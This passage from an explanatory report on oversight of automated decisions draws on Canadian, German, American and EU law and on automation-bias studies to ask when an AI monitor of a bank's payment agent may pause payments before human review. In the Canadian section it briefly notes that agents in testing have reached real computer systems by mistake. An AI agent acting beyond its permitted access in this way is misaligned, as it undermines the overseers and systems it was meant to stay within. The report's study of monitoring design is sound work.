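| Explanation | General explanation on a website | The same, plus individual reasons for a refusal or regulatory action | As for level II | As for level II |
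| Human role | Software may decide alone; staff check quality and can override it | As for level I | A person reviews the output and makes the final decision | As for level III |
| Who approves the system | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The individual reasons must include the main factors behind the software's output and how officers used that output. The draft also requires departments to record complaints and every staff override, and to use these records to correct the system.

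Departments work out the level with a questionnaire. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, it has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the points for precautions deducts 15 per cent from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the level: up to 25 per cent is level I, up to 50 is level II, up to 75 is level III, and anything higher is level IV.

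Suppose a system scores 90 points for risk, or 53 per cent. This puts it at level III, where a person must make the final decision. If the department then earns 62 points for precautions such as consultations and audit trails, the system's score falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent. That moves it to level II, where it may decide alone. The decisions are still just as serious for the people who receive them, though it is reasonable to reward a careful department.

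The weights are also open to question because a grave decision made with simple data could get a low rating. Questions about the system's impact, including how long its effects last and whether they can be undone, account for at most 52 points, and questions about its data for 55. A system with the highest possible score for impact and type of decision, and zero for everything else, would have 60 points and only reach level II, though no real system would score zero on everything else. Under the tool's instructions, departments also choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one, so not knowing the answer to a question about risk can lower a system's score.

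Expert reviewers can catch some wrong ratings, since their first task is to confirm the system's impact level. They need at least five years' relevant experience or an equivalent, must declare conflicts of interest, and should have perhaps one to three months for the review. The department publishes their report, or a summary, before the system goes live. But a system that a department wrongly rates as level I never reaches a reviewer. An outside check would have been worthwhile for the visa-sorting software that the government rated as having "little to no impact".

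The directive is an internal government policy, and a department that ignores it answers to the Treasury Board. It doesn't cover the Canada Revenue Agency, so it wouldn't help the supplier with her tax refund if she lived in Canada. It also exempts national security systems and systems that departments run only in test environments. The testing exemption makes sense when no client is affected, but it would be a poor model for AI developers, who do much of their monitoring during training and testing, where agents have already reached real computer systems by mistake. The *Policy Summer Reading List* from IAB Canada, an advertising trade body, suggests that the directive's standards may spread to private companies, starting with those that sell to the government.

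### How Germany selects tax returns for checking

Germany's tax offices receive far more returns than officials can read. Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code, also in force since 2017, lets them use what it calls risk management systems to choose which ones need a closer look. These systems perform much the same task as a monitor that reads an agent's log, and the law sets four minimum requirements for them:

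1. Officials must examine the cases that the software selects.
2. The system must also pick enough cases at random for a full examination by officials.
3. Officials must be able to choose further cases themselves.
4. The authorities must regularly check whether the system is achieving its purpose.

Of the four, only the random sample can show how much the software misses. Suppose an office receives 100,000 returns and the software selects 5,000. Officials find serious errors in 1,500 of these, a precision of 30 per cent. They also examine 1,000 of the other 95,000 at random and find serious errors in 20. If the same 2 per cent rate holds for all 95,000, the software missed about 1,900. It therefore found 1,500 of roughly 3,400 returns with serious errors, or less than half.

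The statute requires a "sufficient" number of random cases but gives no figure. If harmful cases are very rare, even a large sample may contain none. So an AI developer looking for one dangerous session in a million would need to add other tests, such as planting cases it knows to be harmful.

The officials' power to choose further cases is useful because they may have information that is missing from the software's data. A tax inspector, for example, may know that a restaurant is full every evening even though its tax return shows hardly any income. Similarly, an engineer who has noticed an agent behaving oddly should be able to open its log even if the monitor gave it a low score.

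If the software does not select a return, the office can issue the tax bill without an official reading the return. But taxpayers can easily ask for a human by explaining anything unusual in the return's free-text field, which gives the office a reason to have an official look at the case. The supplier could do the same with a note about her new bank account. Writing a note is far easier than appealing, and it happens before the decision.

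Section 88(5) also prohibits publishing details of the system if this could endanger the uniform and lawful collection of tax. A tax authority can withhold them from the tax court too, although Germany's Federal Fiscal Court can review the refusal. This secrecy can be reconciled with the French and Italian rulings because the German software chooses which returns an official will examine and does not determine what anyone owes. The taxpayer receives a tax bill, can see how the office calculated it, and has a month to object.

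That is a good argument for keeping a monitor's detection methods secret while it only flags sessions for a person to read. It weakens once the flag itself does harm. If the office holds the supplier's refund for three months until an official is free, she loses the use of her money because of criteria she can't see. None of the four requirements sets a time limit. Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether the software keeps selecting the same kind of taxpayer without good reason. The regular checks might reveal this, but the statute requires them to test whether the system achieves its purpose and doesn't mention fairness to the people it selects.

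### Should courts defer to an audit?

American courts usually review an agency's decision by examining the reasons the agency gave. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that this approach works badly for AI, because an agency can always produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how the system reached its result. This matters because federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact.

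Caputo proposes that courts practise "deference to audit". If an agency has documented, tested and monitored its AI system and an independent body has verified this, a court would presume that the technical part of the agency's decision was reasonable. Courts would be more sceptical of an agency that skipped the audit.

The agency would have to keep a file on each system covering its purpose, training data, error rates for different groups, tests against deliberate manipulation, later changes, and the officials responsible. The file would also record what discretion human reviewers have and whether they use it. If an update significantly changed the results, the reasoning or the people affected, the agency would have to update the file, give notice and explain what it expected to happen. Internal units would do the first audits, government watchdogs would check their work, and a central office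 would review the systems with the highest stakes.

A court that found a serious fault in an automated system could order the agency to repair the system, or to disclose a vendor's secrets to the court and the claimants' experts under a confidentiality order. It would not always cancel every decision the system had made, because cancelling millions of decisions could leave people waiting for benefits they were already entitled to.

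Such audits would probably have prevented some of the harm in the American cases. Checking a few hundred of Michigan's fraud findings would have shown that most were wrong. Idaho's formula would have failed any review of the data behind it. In both states, a hearing would have corrected the result for one claimant but left the fault in place for everyone else.

The main objection is that an audit can't replace a hearing. Suppose an audit finds that a system making 500,000 decisions a year is right in 99 per cent of cases. About 5,000 decisions a year are then wrong, and the audit does not identify which. The supplier might know that hers is one of them because she told the tax office about her new account in March and has a copy of the letter, which no test of the system as a whole would find.

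Caputo would keep hearings. The presumption covers only the technical components of a decision, and claimants can rebut it by identifying a specific flaw. Caputo also calls for individual explanations and easier appeals. But officials and judges who have just read that a system passed its audit may give less weight to a claimant who insists that the system is wrong. A claimant without a lawyer is also unlikely to find a flaw in a technical file that professional auditors missed. Courts could reduce these risks by treating an audit as evidence that the agency may go on using the system, while giving it little weight on whether the agency got a particular person's facts right.

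Caputo acknowledges that cost is another weakness. The proposal works only if auditing becomes relatively cheaper as AI systems grow more complex, for instance because agencies can reuse the same tests across many decisions. If auditing costs rise in proportion to complexity, the file will only add paperwork to a system that Caputo already considers overloaded with it.

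## When may a decision take effect before anyone reviews it?

An audit takes months and a hearing usually takes weeks, but a bank's AI agent can pay a forged invoice in seconds. If the monitor had to wait for a clerk, the money would often be gone before anyone looked. Public officials have long faced the same problem with rotten food, drunk drivers and dishonest bankers, and courts have worked out when officials may act first and hear objections later. The most detailed case law is American and interprets the constitutional right to due process, which limits government, so it is again only an analogy for a private bank.

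### The three factors in *Mathews v Eldridge*

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) concerned George Eldridge, who had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 the state agency that monitored his health sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him it had provisionally concluded that he was no longer disabled. He replied that the agency had misdescribed his back condition and already had enough evidence that he could not work. The agency stopped his benefits anyway. He could get a full hearing with a judge only after the benefits stopped, and he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one before. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare payments.

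The Court ruled against Eldridge. To decide what procedure the government owes someone, and when, it weighs three things:

1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong result, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk;
3. the government's interest, including the money and staff that the extra safeguards would take.

Eldridge would get all his back payments if he won, so he stood to lose only the use of the money in the meantime. Disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on need, and the Court thought a disabled worker could often turn to savings, relatives or other public aid. It admitted that the wait for a decision after a hearing exceeded a year. As for mistakes, these decisions rested mostly on doctors' written reports, and Eldridge had been able to answer the agency in writing before it stopped the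 money. Giving everyone a hearing before stopping benefits would cost a good deal, and the Court observed that deserving claimants might end up bearing some of that cost.

The two sides gave very different figures for how often the agency made mistakes. Claimants who appealed as far as a hearing won 58.6 per cent of the time. But officials eventually reversed only 12.2 per cent of all terminations, or 3.3 per cent excluding reversals at the first stage of appeal, which typically took two months. Anyone who uses successful appeals to estimate an AI monitor's error rate must likewise choose whether to divide by the number of appeals heard or by all the monitor's decisions. The Court gave the figures little weight, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove that the original decision was wrong when the agency made it.

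Justice Brennan's dissent pointed out that after the benefits stopped, a lender foreclosed on the Eldridges' home, a creditor took back the furniture, and Eldridge, his wife and their children slept in one bed. The majority reasoned that procedures have to suit the general run of cases and not the rare exceptions. That is a fair way to design a procedure for millions of people, but a poor reason for having no quick route for the exceptions, since back payments would not have returned the house. A bank could follow the majority and hold suspicious payments without a prior review, while still reviewing a supplier's payment first if she is about to miss her rent.

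### Poultry, a racehorse, a banker and a policeman

Eldridge had a chance to reply before he lost anything, but the people in the emergency cases had less opportunity to do so, and sometimes none.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908) upheld the city's power to seize and destroy bad food without first holding a hearing. In October 1906 health inspectors had demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a Chicago cold store, saying the poultry had gone bad. The company replied that it was sound and would keep for three months, which left plenty of time for a hearing. But someone would have had to guard the barrels until then, and even a guard might not have kept them from reaching a shop. The inspectors' opinion did not bind the owner, who could sue for damages afterwards. The officials would then have to prove to a jury that the food had been unfit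 to eat.

The company had complained that the inspectors would destroy the evidence along with the poultry. Putting the burden of proof on the officials partly answers this complaint, since they lose if nobody can still tell what condition the birds were in. The inspectors had also shut down the whole warehouse until the company handed over the barrels. The Court called this "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", though the company's lawyer had not pressed the point. A bank that freezes all its supplier payments because one invoice looks forged is open to a similar objection.

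In *Barry v Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a racing board could suspend a New York harness-racing trainer's licence without first holding a hearing. John Barchi's horse had finished second in a race, and a urine test then showed a drug. Barchi denied any knowledge of it, and two lie-detector tests supported him, but the board suspended his licence for 15 days. The Court held that the board had probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds for suspicion, and that at that stage it could rely on its testing official's word even though no one had yet challenged it. Barchi had also known about the result for 16 days and had given investigators his side of the story.

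Barchi still won, because the law set no date for the later hearing and gave the board up to 30 days after it to decide. He might well have served all 15 days before the board had to prove anything. A bank could easily build the same fault into its own system by holding suspicious payments for a week but allowing itself two weeks to answer complaints.

The U.S. Supreme Court allowed a much longer wait in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988). A grand jury had indicted the president of a small Iowa bank for making false statements to influence the corporation (FDIC), the federal agency that insures bank deposits. The FDIC suspended him the following month without a hearing. He could have had a hearing within 30 days of asking for one and a decision within another 60 days.

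The justices unanimously accepted even the full 90 days, partly because depositors might lose confidence in a bank whose president was facing trial. The grand jury, which was independent of the FDIC, had also already found probable cause, so the suspension was unlikely to be baseless. The Court suggested that a rushed decision could hurt the suspended official too, because an agency in doubt will probably leave the suspension in place. Similarly, a clerk who has thirty seconds to review each flag will tend to confirm the hold, because wrongly confirming it is safer for her than wrongly lifting it.

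*Supreme Court Rules on Due Process Rights of Suspended Employees* (Allred, 1997) describes a similar case, *Gilbert v Homar*. Police arrested Homar, a university police officer in Pennsylvania, on a drug charge on 26 August 1992, and the university suspended him without pay the same day. The charges were dismissed on 1 September, but the university did not hear his side until 18 September. It later demoted him to groundskeeper. The Court held unanimously that the university could suspend him before hearing from him. A prior hearing would have checked whether there were reasonable grounds for the suspension, and the arrest and charges had already shown that there were. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the university had heard him soon enough. The difficult part of the case is the 17 days between the dismissal and the hearing, when he was still losing pay although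 the charges that justified the suspension were gone.

The government, then, needs a pressing reason to act at once, a reliable ground for thinking it is right, and a prompt hearing afterwards. Preventing fraud is a pressing reason, but a reliable ground is harder for a monitor to supply. A laboratory test supported Barchi's suspension and a grand jury's finding supported the banker's, whereas the only ground for holding the supplier's payment may be the monitor's own score. No court has set a percentage for probable cause, but a monitor that is wrong 92 times in 100 hardly gives "substantial assurance", the phrase used in *Mallen*. The bank could strengthen its ground by looking for a second, independent sign of fraud, such as a different name on the new account.

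It could also keep the hold short. Under *Mallen*, the permissible delay depends on how much the person loses by waiting, why the government needs the time, and how likely the first decision is to be mistaken. By that reasoning, evidence far too weak to justify a month's suspension might justify an hour's pause. A person also has to review the decision sooner if the monitor is less reliable.

U.S. Supreme Court justices have disagreed about whether a prompt hearing after the decision is enough. In *MacKey v. Montrym* (1979), the Court upheld a Massachusetts law that suspended drivers' licences for refusing a breath test. The state acted on a police officer's report, which the majority considered unlikely to be wrong, and the driver could get a hearing promptly. The four dissenting justices would require a prior hearing when the facts are in dispute, delay would not demonstrably harm a valid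 public interest, and no later remedy can fully make up for the loss. The supplier might meet all three conditions if the bank could phone her the same afternoon and the invoice was not due until Friday.

### When a full rehearing cures a flawed decision

European human-rights law reaches a similar conclusion through different reasoning. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to a fair hearing within a reasonable time before an independent and impartial tribunal when a decision settles their civil rights or obligations. Officials and professional bodies make the initial decision in many such cases, and they are often neither independent nor set up to hold a proper hearing.

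In *Albert and Le Compte v Belgium* (1983), a case about two doctors disciplined by a medical association, the Strasbourg court held that the first decision need not meet the standards of Article 6 as long as the person can take it to a court that does meet them and has "full jurisdiction". That normally means the court can re-examine the facts as well as the law and overturn the result.

*Tsfayo v United Kingdom* (2006) shows how an appeal can be too limited. A woman who had come to Britain as an asylum seeker applied late for housing benefit. Her case went to a review board, which included councillors from the council that would have had to pay, and the board did not believe her reasons for the delay. The High Court could check whether the board had acted lawfully, but it could not decide for itself whether she was telling the truth, which was the only thing in dispute. The Strasbourg court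 found a violation. That court is less strict about expert questions of policy. In *Bryan v United Kingdom* (1995), it accepted a limited appeal against the decision of a planning inspector, whose procedure already had many of the safeguards of a court.

Whether the supplier has changed her bank is a question of fact, like the one in *Tsfayo*. If she complains and the bank's reviewer checks only that the monitor's score was above the cut-off, nobody has considered whether she is honest. Article 6 binds the state rather than the bank, and it requires the state to give her a court that can decide whether the bank owes her the money. That court is probably too slow and expensive to be much use for an invoice of a few hundred euros.

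Whether a later review can cure a flawed decision is a slightly different question from whether the decision may take effect at once. The European Court of Human Rights came closer to the second question in *Micallef v Malta* (2009). A judge had issued a temporary injunction in a dispute between neighbours, and the appeal judge was the brother of one side's lawyer. The court held that Article 6 normally applies to temporary orders if they effectively decide the right at stake, even for a while. It accepted that some safeguards can wait when an order works only if it is quick, but it required an independent and impartial judge from the start. American law is more permissive here, since the Chicago inspectors and the FDIC were not judges.

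### Stopping trades, workers and posts

EU rules on acting before review differ by industry. Under a 2017 EU regulation on algorithmic trading, an investment firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange where it has placed them. It must also monitor its trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them. The regulation does not specify whether a person or a program cancels the orders. The AI Act has a looser requirement that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it.

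The American firm Knight Capital illustrates the case for such a switch. It lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012, when faulty software flooded the market with orders. Before trading opened that day, its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails did not trigger a halt and nobody acted on them. Cancelling orders also does limited damage to other people. A trader whose counterparty withdraws an unfilled order has lost an opportunity, whereas a supplier whose customer withholds payment has already delivered the goods.

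The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, takes the opposite approach for people who find work through apps. Article 10(5) requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, with no exception for emergencies. It covers the self-employed as well as employees. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a worker generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company.

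After a decision, the directive also lets workers ask for an explanation and a review, according to Equinet's *Directive Summary Platform Work Directive* (2024). If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay adequate compensation if it cannot. The staff who oversee the software have special protection against adverse treatment, which should make it easier for them to overrule its decisions.

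The lack of an emergency exception may cause trouble. If a passenger reports at three in the morning that a driver has threatened her, most people would want the driver's account blocked within minutes. The platform can do that lawfully only if someone with the power to decide is on duty. A large company can afford a night shift and ought to have one for threats of violence. For a small platform, a better compromise might have been to allow an automatic block that lapsed after a few hours unless a person confirmed it.

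The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets an automated decision take effect before a human reviews it, as the copyright rules on upload filters do. A platform may take down a post or suspend an account automatically, but it must give reasons, and the user has at least six months to complain, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not make that decision solely by automated means. Small platforms are mostly exempt.

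Part of the explanation is how fast the harm grows. Faulty trades can ruin a firm in the time it takes to find a manager. A driver who pads fares will do little more damage in a few hours, but he starts losing income as soon as the app locks him out. It also matters who is hurt by a mistaken stop. A trading firm that halts its own trades by mistake mainly hurts itself, so it has every reason to set the switch carefully, whereas a platform that wrongly locks out a driver hurts the driver.

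### Uber's automatic suspensions

Sterling reports that Uber's software suspended drivers it had flagged for taking needless detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. The software did this for several years, and Article 10(5) now forbids the practice.

According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the investigation began with 171 French drivers, who complained through a human-rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. CNIL received their complaint in 2020, and the case went to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The case has led to three fines: €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data outside the EU, and €824,990,000 in August 2026 for the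 automatic deactivations and for telling drivers too little about them.

The GDPR caps such fines at 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. PPC Land puts Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, so the authority could have fined Uber up to €1.78 billion. It imposed a little under half of that. Uber has stopped the practice, and no court has given a final ruling on its appeal.

Uber maintains that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that a person reviewed any such case before the driver permanently lost the account, and that it never automated permanent deactivations, which the authority disputes. It also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers a single year and leaves out everyone suspended on suspicion of fraud, so it is a poor measure of how many people lost income. PersonalData.io,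 a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

For anyone who runs a monitor, the temporary suspensions are the important part of the case. The Dutch authority treated a suspension as a decision in its own right because the driver's income stopped, although operators naturally think of a pause as a step before the real decision. Article 22 also has no general exception for emergencies, so a company that wants to act before review has to rely on one of the ordinary exceptions.

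Uber would have struggled to show much urgency in the detour cases anyway. A passenger who has overpaid by €8 can be refunded a week later, and Uber could have withheld the disputed fare while a person checked the route. Locking the driver out of all work was a far bigger step than the suspected overcharge required.

### When pausing first costs less

The courts weigh how likely a mistake is and how much harm it does on each side, and one can put rough numbers on both. Let *p* be the probability that a flag is correct. On average, pausing first costs less than reviewing first if:

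*p* × (harm done while waiting) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a wrong pause)

Suppose that 8 per cent of the monitor's flags are correct, and that a fraud costs $50,000 if the payment goes out before a clerk reviews it. Waiting for the clerk then costs an average of $4,000 per flag (0.08 × $50,000). If wrongly pausing an honest payment costs $500, pausing before review costs an average of $460 (0.92 × $500), so the bank should pause first. If a wrong pause costs $10,000, perhaps because a supplier stops deliveries and a production line shuts down, pausing first costs an average of $9,200, so the bank should wait for the clerk. The two options cost the same when a wrong pause costs about $4,350.

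A monitor whose alarms are usually false can still justify an immediate pause if mistaken pauses cost little. If a pause costs $500, a precision of 1 per cent would be enough, but a $10,000 pause would require nearly 17 per cent.

The cost of a pause also depends on how long it lasts. If a wrong pause costs $100 an hour, five hours cost $500 and a little over four days cost $10,000. In this example, pausing first makes sense only if someone reviews the flag within about 43 hours. Timing mattered in Barchi's case too, since the board could suspend him at once but had to hear him soon. If a bank justifies pausing by assuming a five-hour review, and then lets the queue grow to a week, that justification no longer holds.

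American courts have used almost the same inequality. When someone asks for an injunction before trial, the judge has to act without knowing who is right. In *American Hospital Supply v Hospital Products* (1986), a federal appeals court in Chicago gave a formula for this decision. The judge should grant the injunction if the probability that the claimant is right, multiplied by the harm to the claimant of refusing it, exceeds the probability that the claimant is wrong, multiplied by the harm to the defendant of granting it. Judge Swygert dissented, objecting that a formula makes a judgment about fairness look more precise than it is.

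That objection has some merit, because every number in the bank's calculation is uncertain. The 8 per cent is only as reliable as the clerks' judgments, and it is an average. A flag on a supplier of ten years who wrote to announce her new account is much less likely to be correct than a flag on a company that appeared last week. The $50,000 may be far too high if the bank can recall a payment, and too low if fraudsters learn that the bank is an easy target. If the monitor keeps flagging the same honest supplier, her fifth late payment may do more damage than the first four together.

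The formula also covers only two options. The bank could instead hold this one invoice and let the agent pay the rest, or ask the supplier to confirm the new account. Either would reduce the harm from a wrong pause, often by more than a better monitor would.

The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected to this method in 1976, arguing that the *Mathews* factors count the value of accurate results but overlook other reasons for a hearing, such as the indignity of having an institution decide about you without listening. If he is right, the supplier has a claim to be heard even if the hearing never changes the outcome. That seems right for decisions that label someone a fraudster, but it is less persuasive for a one-hour payment delay, which involves no accusation if only the clerk ever sees the flag.

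### Who pays for a wrong pause

Most seriously, the calculation omits who bears each loss and simply adds the losses together. Suppose the bank pauses 100 flagged cases, and the flags have 8 per cent precision. The bank avoids eight frauds and saves $400,000, but the 92 honest suppliers lose $500 each, or $46,000 in total. Society as a whole is better off, but the suppliers bear the whole loss and get none of the gain.

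A bank that counts only its own money will pause far too often. A wrong pause costs the bank almost nothing, so by the formula it should pause on almost any suspicion. Even if the monitor is right only once in a thousand flags, pausing saves the bank an average of $50 per flag, while honest suppliers lose an average of $499.50.

The law has several ways to compensate people when a decision takes effect before review and proves to be wrong. The Chicago inspectors had to pay for any food that they could not prove was bad. In American courts, a claimant who wants an injunction before trial normally has to put up security first, so that there is money to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. The Platform Work Directive requires compensation when a platform can't correct its mistake.

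Rules against money laundering take the opposite approach. The European Union (2024) requires member states to let their financial intelligence units, the public bodies that receive reports of suspicious transactions, urgently suspend the use of a bank account. It also protects the units and their staff from liability of any kind for imposing the suspension. The units can lift the suspension as soon as it is no longer necessary. The immunity is understandable, because an official who feared a lawsuit might hesitate while the money left the country. But an honest account holder then bears the losses from a safeguard that benefits everyone else. A public fund would compensate her without making officials hesitate.

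EU law already lets a supplier claim interest on late payments between businesses at eight percentage points above the European Central Bank's reference rate, plus at least €40 in compensation. She cannot claim if the bank was not responsible for the delay, but a bank that chose the monitor and set its cut-off would find that hard to argue. The sums are small and do not help much if she has missed her rent. At 10 per cent, the interest on a €2,000 invoice paid a week late is about €4.

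The bank in the example could pay all 92 suppliers their full $500 and still be $354,000 ahead. If it had to pay them, its calculation would include their losses, and it would have a reason to buy a more accurate monitor or hire another clerk. It would have to pay without waiting for claims, since the suppliers don't know about the monitor.

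## Do human reviewers catch machine errors, and could a second AI replace them?

Hiring another clerk would help the bank's suppliers only if she noticed when the monitor was wrong. Most of the law described so far assumes that a person who looks at a machine's output can usually tell whether it is right. For example, officials must re-examine every passenger whom the screening software picks out, and Article 22 lets people demand human intervention.

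### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the AI Act describes this person's job in some detail. Developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny;
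- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must give the job to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed to a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border authorities are among the most likely users, so the exception could remove much of the protection.

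None of this applies yet, because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. (The proposal to amend the GDPR is separate and still under negotiation.) The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page shows no change to the article's wording. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new application dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

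Article 14 would probably not apply to the bank's monitor even then, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. The article is still a useful description of good review for the bank.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one it names. They point out that the developer has to make it possible for people to be aware of the bias, but the bias arises in the organisation that uses the system. Enforcement will also be hard, because a regulator has to know the right answer to prove that a clerk wrongly deferred to a machine. They suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on how people use AI. One such standard, EN 18229-1, was still forthcoming in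 February 2026, according to VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026).

### Approving a decision and being able to stop one

People use "human in the loop" for two different roles. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them by what happens if the person does nothing. In the first role, the system can't produce a decision without the person, while in the second it goes ahead unless the person intervenes. A system that waits for approval may look nearly the same on screen as one that allows a minute to veto, but a distracted reviewer blocks every decision in the first system and lets every decision through in the second.

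Many lawyers read Article 22 as requiring a human to take part before a decision takes effect, because a decision with no human contribution is "solely automated". Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 requires a way to intervene and someone who is prepared and able to use it.

The bank's clerk can be both a gate and a switch at once. If the monitor automatically holds a payment until she releases it, she is a gate for the release but only a switch for the hold, which took effect without her. The hold is the decision that hurts the supplier. A clerk who reads the log after the invoice has fallen due can only change how the system treats later payments.

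Baum and Laux also distinguish between a reviewer who forms her own view and one who sees the case as the machine represents it. Requiring a person to approve each decision doesn't guarantee that she forms her own view.

### What has become of Green's critique

In 2022 Ben Green, an American scholar of government algorithms, argued that oversight policies rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes his charge that these policies create "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid blame for the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen that gives his argument some support. In it, an algorithm's score did not make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them.

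The starkest support since then comes from breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a product that was wrong three times in ten, so the study shows how much a bad suggestion can mislead people but does not measure how often that happens in practice.

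A 2023 study of knee scans is more encouraging than its most quoted figure. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) correctly reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors that clinicians made with AI assistance. It treats this as the failure that Article 14 anticipates but cannot prevent. In the study, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for torn knee ligaments in the same 200 MRI scans twice, once with AI and once without, in random order and with a 14-day break. The researchers told them how accurate the AI was, showed them examples of its mistakes and warned them not to rely on it completely.

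Accuracy rose from 87.2 per cent without the AI to 96.4 per cent with it, so errors in 8,000 diagnoses fell from roughly 1,020 to 290. Automation bias accounted for 132 of those 290 errors, in which a clinician who had been right alone was wrong when the AI was wrong. In 833 other cases, a correct answer from the AI led a clinician to correct a mistake.

The 132 cases still matter because when the AI was wrong about a scan that a clinician could diagnose correctly alone, the clinician followed the AI about a quarter of the time. The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all denied that the AI had misled them. This is a problem for a law that relies on overseers to "remain aware" of their own bias.

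How often reviewers catch errors seems to depend heavily on the details of the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a mistaken AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. A bank is likely to get the same result if its clerk can confirm a hold with one click but must fill in a form to release the payment. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared cadets at the US military academy with the general public, participants made their own identification before they saw the AI's advice. The measured rate of automation bias was 9.0 per cent in one sample and 3.9 per cent in the other. Answering first may have reduced the bias, but the task was too different from reading mammograms for a proper comparison.

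### Reviewers who ignore the machine

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found nearly the opposite problem in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants had earlier done sums and played a lending game, and each professional was paid according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. A third of the professionals worked alone, a third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men.

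The participants did not follow either system very often, and they followed both at the same rate. Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. But the AI still influenced their choices. They favoured women when working alone, showed no preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women with the generic AI.

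The researchers had told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. Participants therefore had the awareness that Article 14 asks for, but the system still influenced them. The researchers describe the main problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, which the AI Act doesn't mention. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which announced the full report, concludes that organisations should stop relying on individual overseers and design the whole system to counter both human and machine bias. That seems right, although the experiment was a game with only a few euros at stake, which is quite different from deciding who gets a real job or mortgage.

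Judges don't seem to defer much to risk scores either. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews the research on their use in court, including the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases. The trial found no effect, and the review finds no sign that judges use the scores as a shortcut. This is some evidence against automation bias, but little evidence that human oversight works, since a judge who ignores a score hasn't checked it.

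Some of the best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from systems that make many of them. Officials who examined the EU's passenger hits rejected most of them, and Michigan's fraud findings were wrong about half as often when staff had taken some part, though those cases may have differed in other ways. Passenger officials see so many wrong hits that they have good reason to doubt the next one. But someone checking a system that is nearly always right gets little practice at disagreeing with it, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that oversight work erodes the skills it requires.

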